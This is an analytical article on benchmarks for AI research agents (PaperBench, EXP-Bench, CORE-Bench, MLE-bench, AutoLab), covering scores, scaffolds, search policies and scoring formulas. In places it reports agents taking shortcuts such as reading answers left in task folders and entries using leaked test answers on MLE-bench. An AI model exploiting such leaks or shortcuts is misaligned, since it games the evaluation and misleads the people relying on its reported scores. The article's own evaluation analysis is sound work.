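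The judge is accurate enough to separate a score of 21% from one of 6%, and to show that almost none of the agents' experiments reproduced a result, but it is a weak basis for ranking two agents whose scores on code alone differ by a few points. Random variation between attempts makes such ranking harder. With the second scaffold, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper.

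### EXP-Bench

PaperBench agents start from an empty folder, so their failures could come simply from the amount of code they have to write. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents much more to start with. It has 461 tasks from 51 papers published at two leading conferences in 2024. For each task, the agent gets a research question, a short description of the method, and the paper's original code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent must design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion.

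An o3-mini judge compares the design, the code and the conclusion with the original paper's, and a separate program checks whether the code runs. The table gives three of the models, all in OpenHands, a scaffold for coding agents:

| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Code | 20.3% | 35.0% | 26.2% |
| Code runs | 15.0% | 33.2% | 9.3% |
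| Code correct and runs | 2.9% | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Whole experiment | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The best agent completed 0.5% of experiments (last row), or about two. This score understates how well agents did on individual steps, because a single error makes the whole experiment count as a failure. The tasks average 28 graded items each, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would complete only about 5% of experiments.

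The separate scores are low enough to show that agents were failing at execution in 2025. The agents left out essential parts of the code, set up the software environment wrongly and wrote scripts that crashed. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best coder in the table, got only a third of its code to run.

EXP-Bench gives only weak support to the idea that agents execute better than they plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored twice as high on code as on design, but o3-mini scored about the same on both, and the design score measures how closely an agent's design matches the paper's. On average, o3-mini's conclusions were 21.0% correct, though its code was both correct and working only 2.9% of the time. Some of its correct conclusions must have come from something other than a sound experiment, perhaps general knowledge of the field.

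### Reproduction with the code supplied

An easier task is to run existing code and check that it gives the published result. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tested this with 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The best agent it tested scored 60% on the easiest of three levels. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short description file, and must install the right software, find the right script and run it.

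Agents have now nearly solved that level. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of strong agents and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left in the folder. On their corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Many agents also did well on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which suggests that developers had not just tuned them to the original fields.

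Scores at this level still depend on the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark. Testing it only in CORE-Agent would have suggested that it could reproduce about half of these papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, where it scored 100%, than in Anthropic's scaffold, where it scored 92.3%.

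Part of the difference comes from how agents respond when the original code breaks. They can find the cause and patch it, or they can abandon the code and write their own version. Runs that patched succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for runs that rewrote. Agents in Codex CLI patched in 82% of cases, against 49% in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues found almost the same gap in success (96% against 68%) on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so it doesn't seem to arise just because agents rewrite on harder tasks. Some of the rewrites may still have followed a failed patch. Agents are often said to backtrack too little, but here they seem to have abandoned the original code too readily.

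Agents were also poor at judging their own answers. Across repeated runs of five OpenAI models, 93% of answers were correct, but the models' average stated confidence was 32.1%. Their confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. It fell as failed commands increased, although failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. An agent can therefore do the work without knowing when a question is settled, a strategic weakness that the 100% score does not measure.

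Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment on 20 papers, with five team members as participants. At least one person attempted each paper alone, and at least one attempted it with GPT-5.4, with a three-hour limit per attempt. People working alone took 2.11 times as long. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything itself after the initial setup. In another, it spent a long time on a wrong approach before asking for help and proposing the one that worked. The experiment measured speed but not correctness, because nobody had independently checked what the code should produce.

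Agents may get results like these by remembering the papers, which are public. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested this by asking agents to identify papers from anonymized replication files. They rarely could, and their performance did not differ between papers from before and after the model's training cutoff.

### Rebuilding from nothing in 2026

Scores on PaperBench have also risen steeply. The highest published score is 93.0%, which Alibaba's Qwen team reported for Qwen3.8-Max in August. The team's results table also lists 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 64.8% for the previous Qwen model.

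These are Code-Dev scores, and nobody reran the submissions, so the 93.0% is comparable to o1's 43.4% in 2025 and not to the best agent's 21.0% on the full test. The comparison with o1 is only approximate because the Qwen team used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge instead of o3-mini. The company reported these figures itself, and The Decoder notes that independent verification is still pending in *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*.

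Memorization is a more serious concern here than in 2025. The original code for nearly all of the 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it in training.

*ReproAgent* (2026) compares scores from two different versions of PaperBench. Its scaffold keeps the method, training and evaluation code consistent with one another, and it scores 73.7% on Code-Dev with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper compares this with 19.8% for the basic 2025 scaffold, a gain of 53.9 points. But the 19.8% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on the full test. That older model scored 35.4% on the Code Development criteria alone, which cuts the gain to about 38 points, and some of the gain must come from the newer model.

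Still, a change of judge can't easily explain an increase from 43% to around 90%. Current agents can very probably turn a paper into code that a careful reader would accept, which is an advance in execution. But the code must also run and give the right numbers, and in 2025 agents failed at that.

The best evidence from 2026 on rebuilding published experiments is in physics. *PRBench*, published in March 2026, asks agents to reproduce the numerical results of physics papers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%. Agents did well at understanding the papers' methods and following instructions, but most scored below 20 on reproducing the data, and none completed a task from start to finish.

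The same model in Codex CLI had solved 97.4% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks and 89.5% of the new ones from engineering, physics and other fields, so the unfamiliar subject can't account for much of the difference. The agent could nearly always get the published number when it had the original code, but usually could not when it had to write the code itself. GPT-5.3-Codex is several months older than the models in the Qwen team's table, so newer agents may have narrowed the gap.

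## MLE-bench: Kaggle competitions and the search programs built around models

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. Unlike in PaperBench, the agent knows how it will be scored and may choose its own method. In October 2024 the best agent earned a medal in about 17% of attempts. By early 2026 the best rate was 61% among systems whose developers had not declared any use of leaked test answers, and reported rates for newer systems exceed 70%. Part of the rise comes from better models and part from search programs that people wrote around them. These programs choose which attempt to extend and when to stop, so a high medal rate doesn't show that the model made those strategic decisions.

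### How an agent wins a medal

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted community contests, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Each competition they kept comes with its description, data, scoring code and final human ranking. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so for those competitions they held back part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. As a result, agents and people were often tested on different data.

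An agent earns the medal that its score would have won on the human ranking:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

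In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 200 win at least a bronze medal and the top 14 win gold. MLE-bench's main measure, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that reach at least bronze. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. Agents have newer tools than many of the original competitors had, since some of the benchmark's contests date from 2012 and 2013, but the competitors often had weeks or months to work.

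Chan and colleagues sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. There are 22 Low competitions (under two hours), 38 Medium (two to ten hours) and 15 High (more than ten). The standard setup allows 24 hours and one GPU per attempt, so one pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Many groups therefore test only on the Low competitions, known as the Lite set.

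### What the 2024 agents did with their time

Chan and colleagues first ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. In OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, the model tended to end its runs early, sometimes within minutes, although it was instructed to keep improving its solution for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting it for a better one. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE raised the rate to 16.9%. The same team ran all of these tests on the same hardware, and switching from OpenHands to AIDE and switching models each roughly doubled the medal rate.

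The logs also show planning failures. Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run, and they rarely mentioned how long their code would take. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU but found no sign of its use in the logs they read. GPT-4o's medal rate was 10.2% with two GPUs, 8.7% with one and 9.1% with none, differences well within the noise.

GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% with 100 hours, and o1-preview's doubled to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts counted. In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues defend the second figure by arguing that a user can run many attempts and keep the best. However, experiments with search programs suggest that picking the best attempt is harder than it sounds.

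### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, treat an agent such as AIDE as a search through complete programs, each a script that trains a model and writes out predictions. The scaffold needs a score for each script, a search policy (the rule for choosing which script to work on next) and a set of requests to send to the language model. AIDE's three main requests are to draft a new solution, debug a script that crashed, and improve a working script by making exactly one change.

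The script computes its validation score from the training data. It splits the data into five parts, trains on four and evaluates on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been held out once, and averages the five results.

AIDE's search is greedy, which means that it always builds on the current leader:

1. Ask the model for a few separate first drafts, and run them.
2. If a script has crashed, ask the model to repair it.
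3. Otherwise, take the script with the highest validation score and ask for one change.
4. Run the new script, record its score, and go back to step 2.
5. When the time or the allowance of attempts runs out, submit the script with the highest validation score.

Suppose one draft uses decision trees and scores 0.80, while another uses a neural network and scores 0.76 but has far more room to improve. Greedy search will keep refining the decision trees and never return to the network unless the trees fall behind.

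Tree search is a remedy for this. It stores each script as a branch of the script it came from. To choose where to work, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the branch's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The second term grows when the search has neglected a branch. Suppose the search has visited the decision trees eight times and the network twice, and c is 0.25. The trees get 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93 and the network gets 0.76 + 0.27 = 1.03, so the network is next. With c at zero, the trees would win again. Once the search reaches the end of a branch, the model writes several new versions of that script, the software runs them, and their scores update the averages all the way back up.

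Evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of scripts, called the population. It picks a parent at random, favoring scripts with higher scores. If four scripts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their chances are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The model then either improves the parent or combines it with a second one, and the new script replaces the weakest in the population.

### How much the search policy matters

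Toledo and colleagues compared these policies on the Lite set, mainly with DeepSeek's R1 model. Their best agent, which used tree search, raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. But tree search and evolutionary search made hardly any difference when the agent kept AIDE's original requests.

Most of the gain came from rewriting the requests. The software now asks for simple solutions first and more elaborate ones as attempts accumulate. When it asks for a new idea, it shows the model only the other attempts that started from the same script, which steers the model away from repeating them. With these requests, plain greedy search scored 45.5%, compared with 39.8% in a comparable run of the original AIDE. Tree search added only about two points. *FML-bench* (2026) likewise found that a simple greedy agent came close to the best tree search.

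An agent's score also depends on the machine and software it runs on. Chan and colleagues tested AIDE with o1-preview, and it scored 35.2% on MLE-bench Lite. Toledo and colleagues ran the same combination in their own environment, which had a more powerful GPU, and it scored 45.9%.

The policies were all weak at picking which script to submit. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation score kept rising while its hidden test score levelled off and dipped slightly. When hundreds of scripts are compared on the same data, the top score reflects luck as well as quality. Choosing the final script by its hidden test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. Submitting the three scripts with the highest validation scores, and counting the best of them, recovered about 10 points.

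Longer runs made the problem worse. In runs of up to 90 hours, the greedy agent with the new requests peaked at about 53% and then declined. A careful researcher would at some point stop trusting a score used so often, but the rule in these agents relies on it to the end. *AIRA₂* (2026), a later system, uses a more reliable evaluation that the agent cannot see. On a 30-competition subset, it beat or matched an average of 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, so the extra time no longer hurt performance.

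### Two years of leaderboard entries

By February 2026, PiEvolve and MLEvolve shared the highest medal rate, 61.3%, among entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard without a declared leak. Disarray had 77.8%, but its developers declared that it had used leaked test answers.

Later papers report higher scores without going through the leaderboard. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports 70.2% in 24 hours. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% (57 medals) from a single run with twice the standard time. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, so *Praxist* (2026) keeps its results separate from the leaderboard, where entrants follow different conventions and average over several runs.

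The leaderboard can still serve as a natural experiment, because some pairs of entries share a model or a system:

| Main difference | First entry | Second entry | Medal rate | Other known differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | AIDE, o1-preview | R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 17.1% → 22.4% | Different teams, seven months apart |
| Scaffold | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7% → 59.6% | 12 hours against 24 |
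| Scaffold version | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% → 59.6% | Eleven weeks of development |
| Model | R&D-Agent, o1-preview | R&D-Agent, o3 and GPT-4.1 | 22.4% → 30.2% | Two models instead of one, three months apart |
| Model | R&D-Agent, o3 and GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 30.2% → 35.1% | 24 hours against 12 |
| Time | PiEvolve, 12 hours | PiEvolve, 24 hours | 52.0% → 61.3% | None listed, though both had unfinished runs that count as failures |

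The leaderboard doesn't list hardware, which could affect every comparison except perhaps the last. The first, between R&D-Agent and AIDE, is the least reliable. R&D-Agent gained about four competitions over AIDE, nearly three of them in the Lite set, where it scored 48.2% against AIDE's 35.9%. Toledo and colleagues got most of that improvement from AIDE itself by changing the environment.

The jump from 38.7% to 59.6% is the largest in the table, but it came with both a new scaffold and twice the time. The two versions of Famou-Agent are a better test of the scaffold's effect because both used the same model for 24 hours. The newer version won medals in 12 more competitions, eight of them rated Medium. Unless the hardware changed a great deal, the developers gained 16 percentage points in eleven weeks by changing the scaffold.

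R&D-Agent scored higher with each newer model. The gain from switching to GPT-5 probably understates the model's contribution, because that entry had half the time. But the scaffold was also under development between May and September 2025, so some of the gain may come from changes to the scaffold.

PiEvolve's pair of results gives the cleanest comparison, with seven more medals after its time was doubled. A better scaffold can also raise the score. MLEvolve reached a medal rate of 61.3% in 12 hours with the same main model, Gemini 3 Pro, although PiEvolve also used GPT-5 for some parts. The model, the scaffold and the time budget have each moved scores by about ten points, so a medal rate describes the whole system rather than the model alone.

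Medal rate is also a coarse measure, so small differences in it are weak grounds for ranking two agents. *MLE-World* (2026) found that one competition supplied 17 of the 31 gold medals in its experiments, while nine competitions yielded no medals. AIDE won twice as many golds as a rival policy, but the rival beat more human entrants on average and produced a valid submission 96.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for AIDE.

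### Who makes the strategic decisions

In the opening example with the small maths model, the agent itself chose to drop data cleaning and to stop at 7:20. In AIDE the software makes most such choices. ScienceFlow hands several of them back to the model:

| Decision | AIDE | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Which earlier attempt to build on | Software: the highest validation score | Model, from a list of saved states |
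| Whether to refine or change direction | Software: after the first drafts, always refine or repair | Model |
| How much to change at once | Designers' prompt: one thing | Model |
| What to change | Model | Model |
| When to reconsider the plan | Software: after every script | Software: when the model stops acting or its context is nearly full |
| Which result to submit | Software: the highest validation score | Software: the highest validation score |

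People wrote AIDE's rules before the agent saw any competition. So when o1-preview with AIDE wins a medal, the ideas and the code come from the model, but much of the persistence and all of the choice between attempts come from those rules. GPT-4o tended to end its runs early in the scaffolds that let it decide when to stop, and AIDE's rule against stopping probably accounts for a good part of GPT-4o's higher score with AIDE.

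Besides persistence, other systems use settings or knowledge prepared in advance. *MLEvolve* (2026) fixes the number of first drafts, the number of parallel branches and the maximum number of steps beforehand, and uses the same settings for all 75 competitions. ML-Master 2.0, the system in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), builds up prior knowledge from 407 other Kaggle competitions before it attempts any in the benchmark, much as a person would learn what tends to win by working through that many.

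Google's MLE-STAR starts by searching the web for current models. *MLE-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025) explains that agents tend to fall back on familiar methods. For image classification, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a design from 2015, whereas MLE-STAR mostly chose newer models. MLE-STAR then removes or alters one part of the script at a time to find which part affects the score most, and concentrates on that part. This is an ablation study, which researchers commonly use to decide where to spend their effort, and MLE-STAR's designers made it a compulsory step. MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of Lite attempts, against 25.8% for the best earlier system in the comparison.

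A more sophisticated search rule may contribute rather little, though. Toledo and colleagues gained only about two points by replacing greedy search, a crude rule that uses no knowledge of the problem, with something better. The model still has to think of a method that can win, so it did part of the strategy as well as the execution. People supplied the habits of a disciplined researcher, such as continuing to work, keeping records and changing one thing at a time, and the model chose the methods.

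A defender of the agents could reply that none of this needs a person any more. A greedy loop takes little code, and a current model could write one or carry out the same routine unaided. ScienceFlow is the best evidence for this on MLE-bench. The model periodically reviews its saved states, their validation scores and the remaining budget, picks a state to resume, and decides whether to continue that line of work or abandon it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, the system outscored every leaderboard entry without a declared leak.

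That result shows that a 2026 model can make these choices well enough to reach a high score, but not that it chooses better than a fixed rule would, because ScienceFlow also had a newer model than those entries and up to two GPUs. Its designers also still decide when the model must stop and reconsider, something the 2024 agents failed to do without prompting. The next section covers some newer work in which software improves the scaffold automatically.

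### Harder competitions

Medal rates fall as the competitions get harder, though less steeply than they used to:

| System | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview (2024) | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| Toledo and colleagues' greedy agent, o3 (2025) | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro (2026) | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Disarray, four models, declared leak (2026) | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

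In 2024, scores fell more than fourfold from Low to Medium competitions, but by 2026 they fell by less than a third. High competitions were no harder than Medium ones for the two older systems, so the time an engineer needs imperfectly predicts how hard a competition is for agents.

Results also varied widely between competitions, which the averages don't show. In 20 runs per competition, Toledo and colleagues' agent won gold every time in a 2012 contest on detecting insults but never won a medal in 5 of the 22 Low contests. One of those five was on identifying dog breeds, a task an engineer could presumably tackle in an afternoon.

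The fall with difficulty has at least two possible causes: weak strategy and limited computing time. Harder competitions tend to have more data (3.3 terabytes for the full benchmark, against 158 gigabytes for the Lite set), so each training run takes longer and the agent gets fewer attempts. Trial and error then works less well, and choosing the right approach early matters more. But a faster computer or more time would also help. When PiEvolve's time doubled, five of its seven extra medals came from Medium competitions, so some of the apparent limit on the agent is due to its computing budget.

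### Leaked answers and remembered methods

In four of the competitions, the agent can recover test answers from the files it receives. One asks which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and its data include the name of the person who gave the pizza, if known. Two others, on locating smartphones and on kidney images, include extra files that make a perfect or nearly perfect score trivial. The fourth is about recognizing gestures. The maintainers have postponed repairs until the second version of the benchmark so that existing scores stay comparable.

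Since April 2025 the leaderboard has marked entries whose developers say their agent used leaked answers. Unmarked entries may still have used leaks that nobody declared. An agent could also use leaked answers unintentionally, by training on every column in the data.

The four known leaks can't explain Disarray's lead. It won about 58 medals per pass through the benchmark. Removing all four leaking competitions and four medals would still leave it with about 54 medals in 71 competitions, or 76.5%. Either it found other leaks or its combination of four strong models is better. Not every agent benefited from the known leaks, either. Toledo and colleagues' agent won a medal in 40% of its attempts at the pizza competition, 5% at the kidney image competition and none at the gesture competition.

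Developers can also leak information without meaning to. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports on a campaign over the Lite set in which developers saw the test grades between rounds, and the grades influenced how they changed the agent in the next round. It counts the best result for each competition, and acknowledges that this does not estimate how often a finished agent would win a medal in one attempt.

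Kaggle winners often publish their methods, so a model that read those posts in training could recall a winning strategy instead of working one out. This is harder to detect than leaked answers, and it matters more for judging strategy because the final score doesn't distinguish recalling the right approach from choosing it. Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4o. Its medal rate was 8.5% with the original competition descriptions and 8.4% with versions rewritten to hide their origin, and it did no better on competitions whose discussion pages it seemed to know. The paper does not extend this finding to later models, which have scored much higher.

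### The same scaffolds on medical images

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) gives some idea of how far these systems transfer beyond Kaggle. Its 20 medical-imaging competitions involve long training runs, large and complex images, and specialized data preparation. The paper tested three scaffolds that also appear on the MLE-bench leaderboard, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, with models including GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human entrants, at or near the bottom.

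On MLE-bench, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had won medals in 35.1% of attempts, so both the search policy and the model could succeed on some problems. Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in both domain knowledge and engineering. A search policy can't make up for a lack of domain knowledge, since it only chooses among the scripts that the model writes. If every draft starts from an unsuitable method, greedy search will only find the best of those drafts. The engineering failures are a matter of execution, and they show that agents that code reliably on familiar problems don't do so on every kind of data. There were signs of this in the early MLE-bench results in 2024, when o1-preview with AIDE won no medals in image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) or object detection, though it won medals in 60% of attempts at image regression (predicting a number from an image).

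The scaffolds tested in ReX-MLE are older than the systems that now lead on MLE-bench, and a newer one might do better. Until someone tests a newer one on ReX-MLE, a medal rate of 61% or 76% is evidence only about competitions like Kaggle's, where the data are clean, the metric is fixed and good methods are widely known.

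## Studies that score strategy and execution separately

Two studies from 2026 tried to separate poor choices of approach from poor coding, which a medal rate does not distinguish. Li and colleagues scored each run on choosing a direction, delivering working results, and using feedback. *FML-bench* gave six agents the same model and code editor, so only their search rules differed.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents execute reliably and vary more in the other two skills. Their scores support this only weakly, because each skill is scored on its own scale and the score for choosing a direction closely tracks the final result. They also ran experiments, such as erasing an agent's memory halfway through a run, that are more informative than the scores.

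### The AutoLab tasks

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 tasks drawn from problems that researchers and engineers had met in their own work. In each task, the agent receives a working but deliberately poor program and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Seven tasks involve training or running models, 15 involve speeding up system software such as sorting and hashing, 10 are puzzles that depend on one key insight, and four use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs.

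A hidden verifier compares the result with the starting program and with an expert's solution that the agent never sees. There are two scales. When the aim is speed or something else that can improve many times over, the score is

½ × log(start / agent) / log(start / expert),

kept between 0 and 1. An agent that matches the expert scores 0.5. When the measure has natural limits, as accuracy does, the score is the share of the expert's improvement that the agent achieved, so matching the expert scores 1. In one speed task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got it down to 18, which works out at about 0.93.

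Xu and colleagues tested 17 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50. They found that persistence predicted success better than the quality of the first attempt did. On the 18-millisecond task, Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changing and measuring in about 40 minutes, whereas xAI's Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped. They also read all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the runs by their 11 main models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and some others often used up the whole budget without submitting anything, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration.

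Running out of time and stopping early are both strategic failures. But the link between persistence and success comes from comparing different models, and a stronger model may keep going because it still has good ideas.

### How the three scores work

Li and colleagues ran seven models three times on each of the 36 tasks, for 756 runs. Most of the models were newer than those in the AutoLab study. In these runs, all seven used Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding agents. These runs and the further experiments described below cost roughly $100,000 in model fees. Li and colleagues published the study in August through the LongCat group at Meituan, a Chinese company whose own model finished sixth of the seven.

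The agents had to save a labelled version of their work after each change. A verifier scored these versions, and the three process scores are calculated from that record using fixed rules, with no model acting as judge.

Solution Framing depends on how high the score climbs and how early. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the best score reached by each version, counting the starting program as the first. A run with fewer than 20 versions keeps its last best score for the remaining places. Then

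Framing = ⅓ × (average of h₁ to h₅ + average of h₆ to h₁₀ + average of h₁₁ to h₂₀).

The execution score is the average score of every version after the starting program. A version scores 0 if it fails to run, or if it gives wrong answers on a task that checks for them. A valid version scores 1 if the agent had no failed attempts to compile the code on the way to it, 0.85 after one failed attempt, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three, and 0.50 after four or more.

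Feedback Control is the average of retention and recovery, or retention alone if the run had no setbacks. Retention is the final score divided by the highest score in the run. Recovery gives the agent credit for regaining score after a setback, which is a drop of more than 0.01 from one version to the next. The credit for each setback is the share of the loss the agent regained, divided by the number of versions it took to do so. Testing extra candidates between saved versions reduces this credit by up to half.

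Here is an invented run with five changes:

| Version | Score | Best so far | Failed builds | Execution credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first five best scores average 0.36 and the later ones are all 0.60, so Framing is 0.52. Execution is 0.94. The agent kept its best result, so retention is 1. It took two versions to regain the score it lost at version 3, so recovery is 0.5, and Feedback Control is 0.75.

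If the agent had saved version 1 and quit, its Framing score would have fallen to 0.28, but its Execution and Feedback Control scores would both have been a perfect 1.00.

### What the seven models scored

| Model | Final score, average of three runs | Framing | Execution | Feedback Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
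| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Range over all seven models | 0.502 to 0.739 | 0.473 to 0.612 | 0.880 to 0.967 | 0.772 to 0.928 |

Li and colleagues point out that Execution scores are high for every model and vary the least. They infer that more training in writing and running code is unlikely to be the main way to improve agents in general. They also stress that models with similar results can have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same final score and identical Framing scores, but GPT-5.5 scores higher on Execution and Gemini scores higher on Feedback Control.

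Scores also differ by type of task. CUDA tasks had the lowest Framing (0.370) and Execution (0.850) scores but a high Feedback Control score (0.924). Model-development tasks had the highest Execution score (0.985) and the lowest Feedback Control score (0.743). Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents struggle to find and build effective optimizations on CUDA tasks, while in model development they easily produce something that runs but have trouble keeping their gains.

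Scores also varied considerably across the three runs. The strongest and weakest models differ by 0.237 in average score but by only 0.122 in their best of three runs, so the weaker models can reach good solutions, just less often.

### Why Framing and Execution can't be compared

GPT-5.5 scored 0.555 for Framing and 0.958 for Execution, but the gap doesn't show that it carries out work much better than it chooses what work to do, because the two scores are measured differently. Framing depends on the verifier's score, which depends on an expert's solution, while Execution only measures whether the program gave valid output.

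On the speed tasks, a model could choose directions as well as an expert and still get a low Framing score. An agent that matches the expert with its first change scores 0.5 from then on, which gives it a Framing score of 0.47, about the same as the lowest model average in the study. Even an agent whose first change earned a perfect score would get only 0.93, because the starting program takes up the first position.

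The spreads are also hard to compare. Scores span a range of 0.139 on Framing and 0.087 on Execution, but the weakest model on Execution lost 12 of 100 points and the strongest lost 3.3. Measured by points lost, the weakest model's work goes wrong nearly four times as often as the strongest's, so the narrower range on Execution does not mean the difference is small.

Framing also adds little information beyond the final score. For the four models in the table, Framing divided by the final score is 0.83, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.84. The two would naturally move together, since both come from the same verifier and both depend directly on a run's best score. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) argues that researchers have not asked what process scores for agents add once the outcome of a run is known. In its experiments on writing software tests, telling a model judge the outcome changed the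 judge's scores more than showing it evidence about the process did. Li and colleagues avoid the problem of a swayed judge by using fixed rules, but the nearly constant ratio still raises the question of what Framing adds to the final score.

The biggest difficulty is that a good idea doesn't raise the score until the agent has coded it well. On the 750-millisecond speed task, Li and colleagues compared two continuations of the same Gemini run, one with its memory and one without. Both settled on the same overall plan, but only the one that remembered its tuned code benefited from it. The other could not recover the settings that had made the code fast. Although the plans were equally good, one would count as a better direction than the other under Framing. Low Framing on CUDA tasks may therefore largely reflect how hard GPU code is to write, and finding out would require judging the plan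 separately. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research in quantitative finance, partly does this. Its annotators check how much of a source report's core method the agent's plan covers, while logs record how many of the agent's hypotheses fail engineering checks.

### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more detail

Some simpler counts that Li and colleagues report alongside the scores explain the contrast between these two models:

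| Average per run | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that the verifier scored | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| First version's score as a share of the run's best | 45% | 84% |
| Versions with at least one failed build | 0.8% | 17.6% |
| Setbacks per version | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Recovery credit after a setback | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Share of the best score kept to the end | 96% | 99% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 received identical Framing scores, but Gemini got most of its score on its first attempt and changed little afterward, while GPT-5.5 started lower and improved.

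Gemini leads on Feedback Control, but it and LongCat-2.0 score well mainly because they made few changes and kept the results. A run of two or three versions has few chances to go wrong, and a run without a setback is scored only on retention. Gemini recovered from setbacks about half as well as GPT-5.5 did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short run may score highly without showing that the agent can recover from a setback.

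GPT-5.5's lead on Execution is also less clear than it looks. A failed build takes away at most half of a valid version's credit, so failed builds can account for up to 9 of the 11 points that Gemini lost. Depending on how many points they account for, between 2% and 11% of Gemini's versions failed to produce a valid result, compared with about 4% for GPT-5.5. Gemini may have been either more reliable than GPT-5.5 or much less reliable once it had finished fixing its code.

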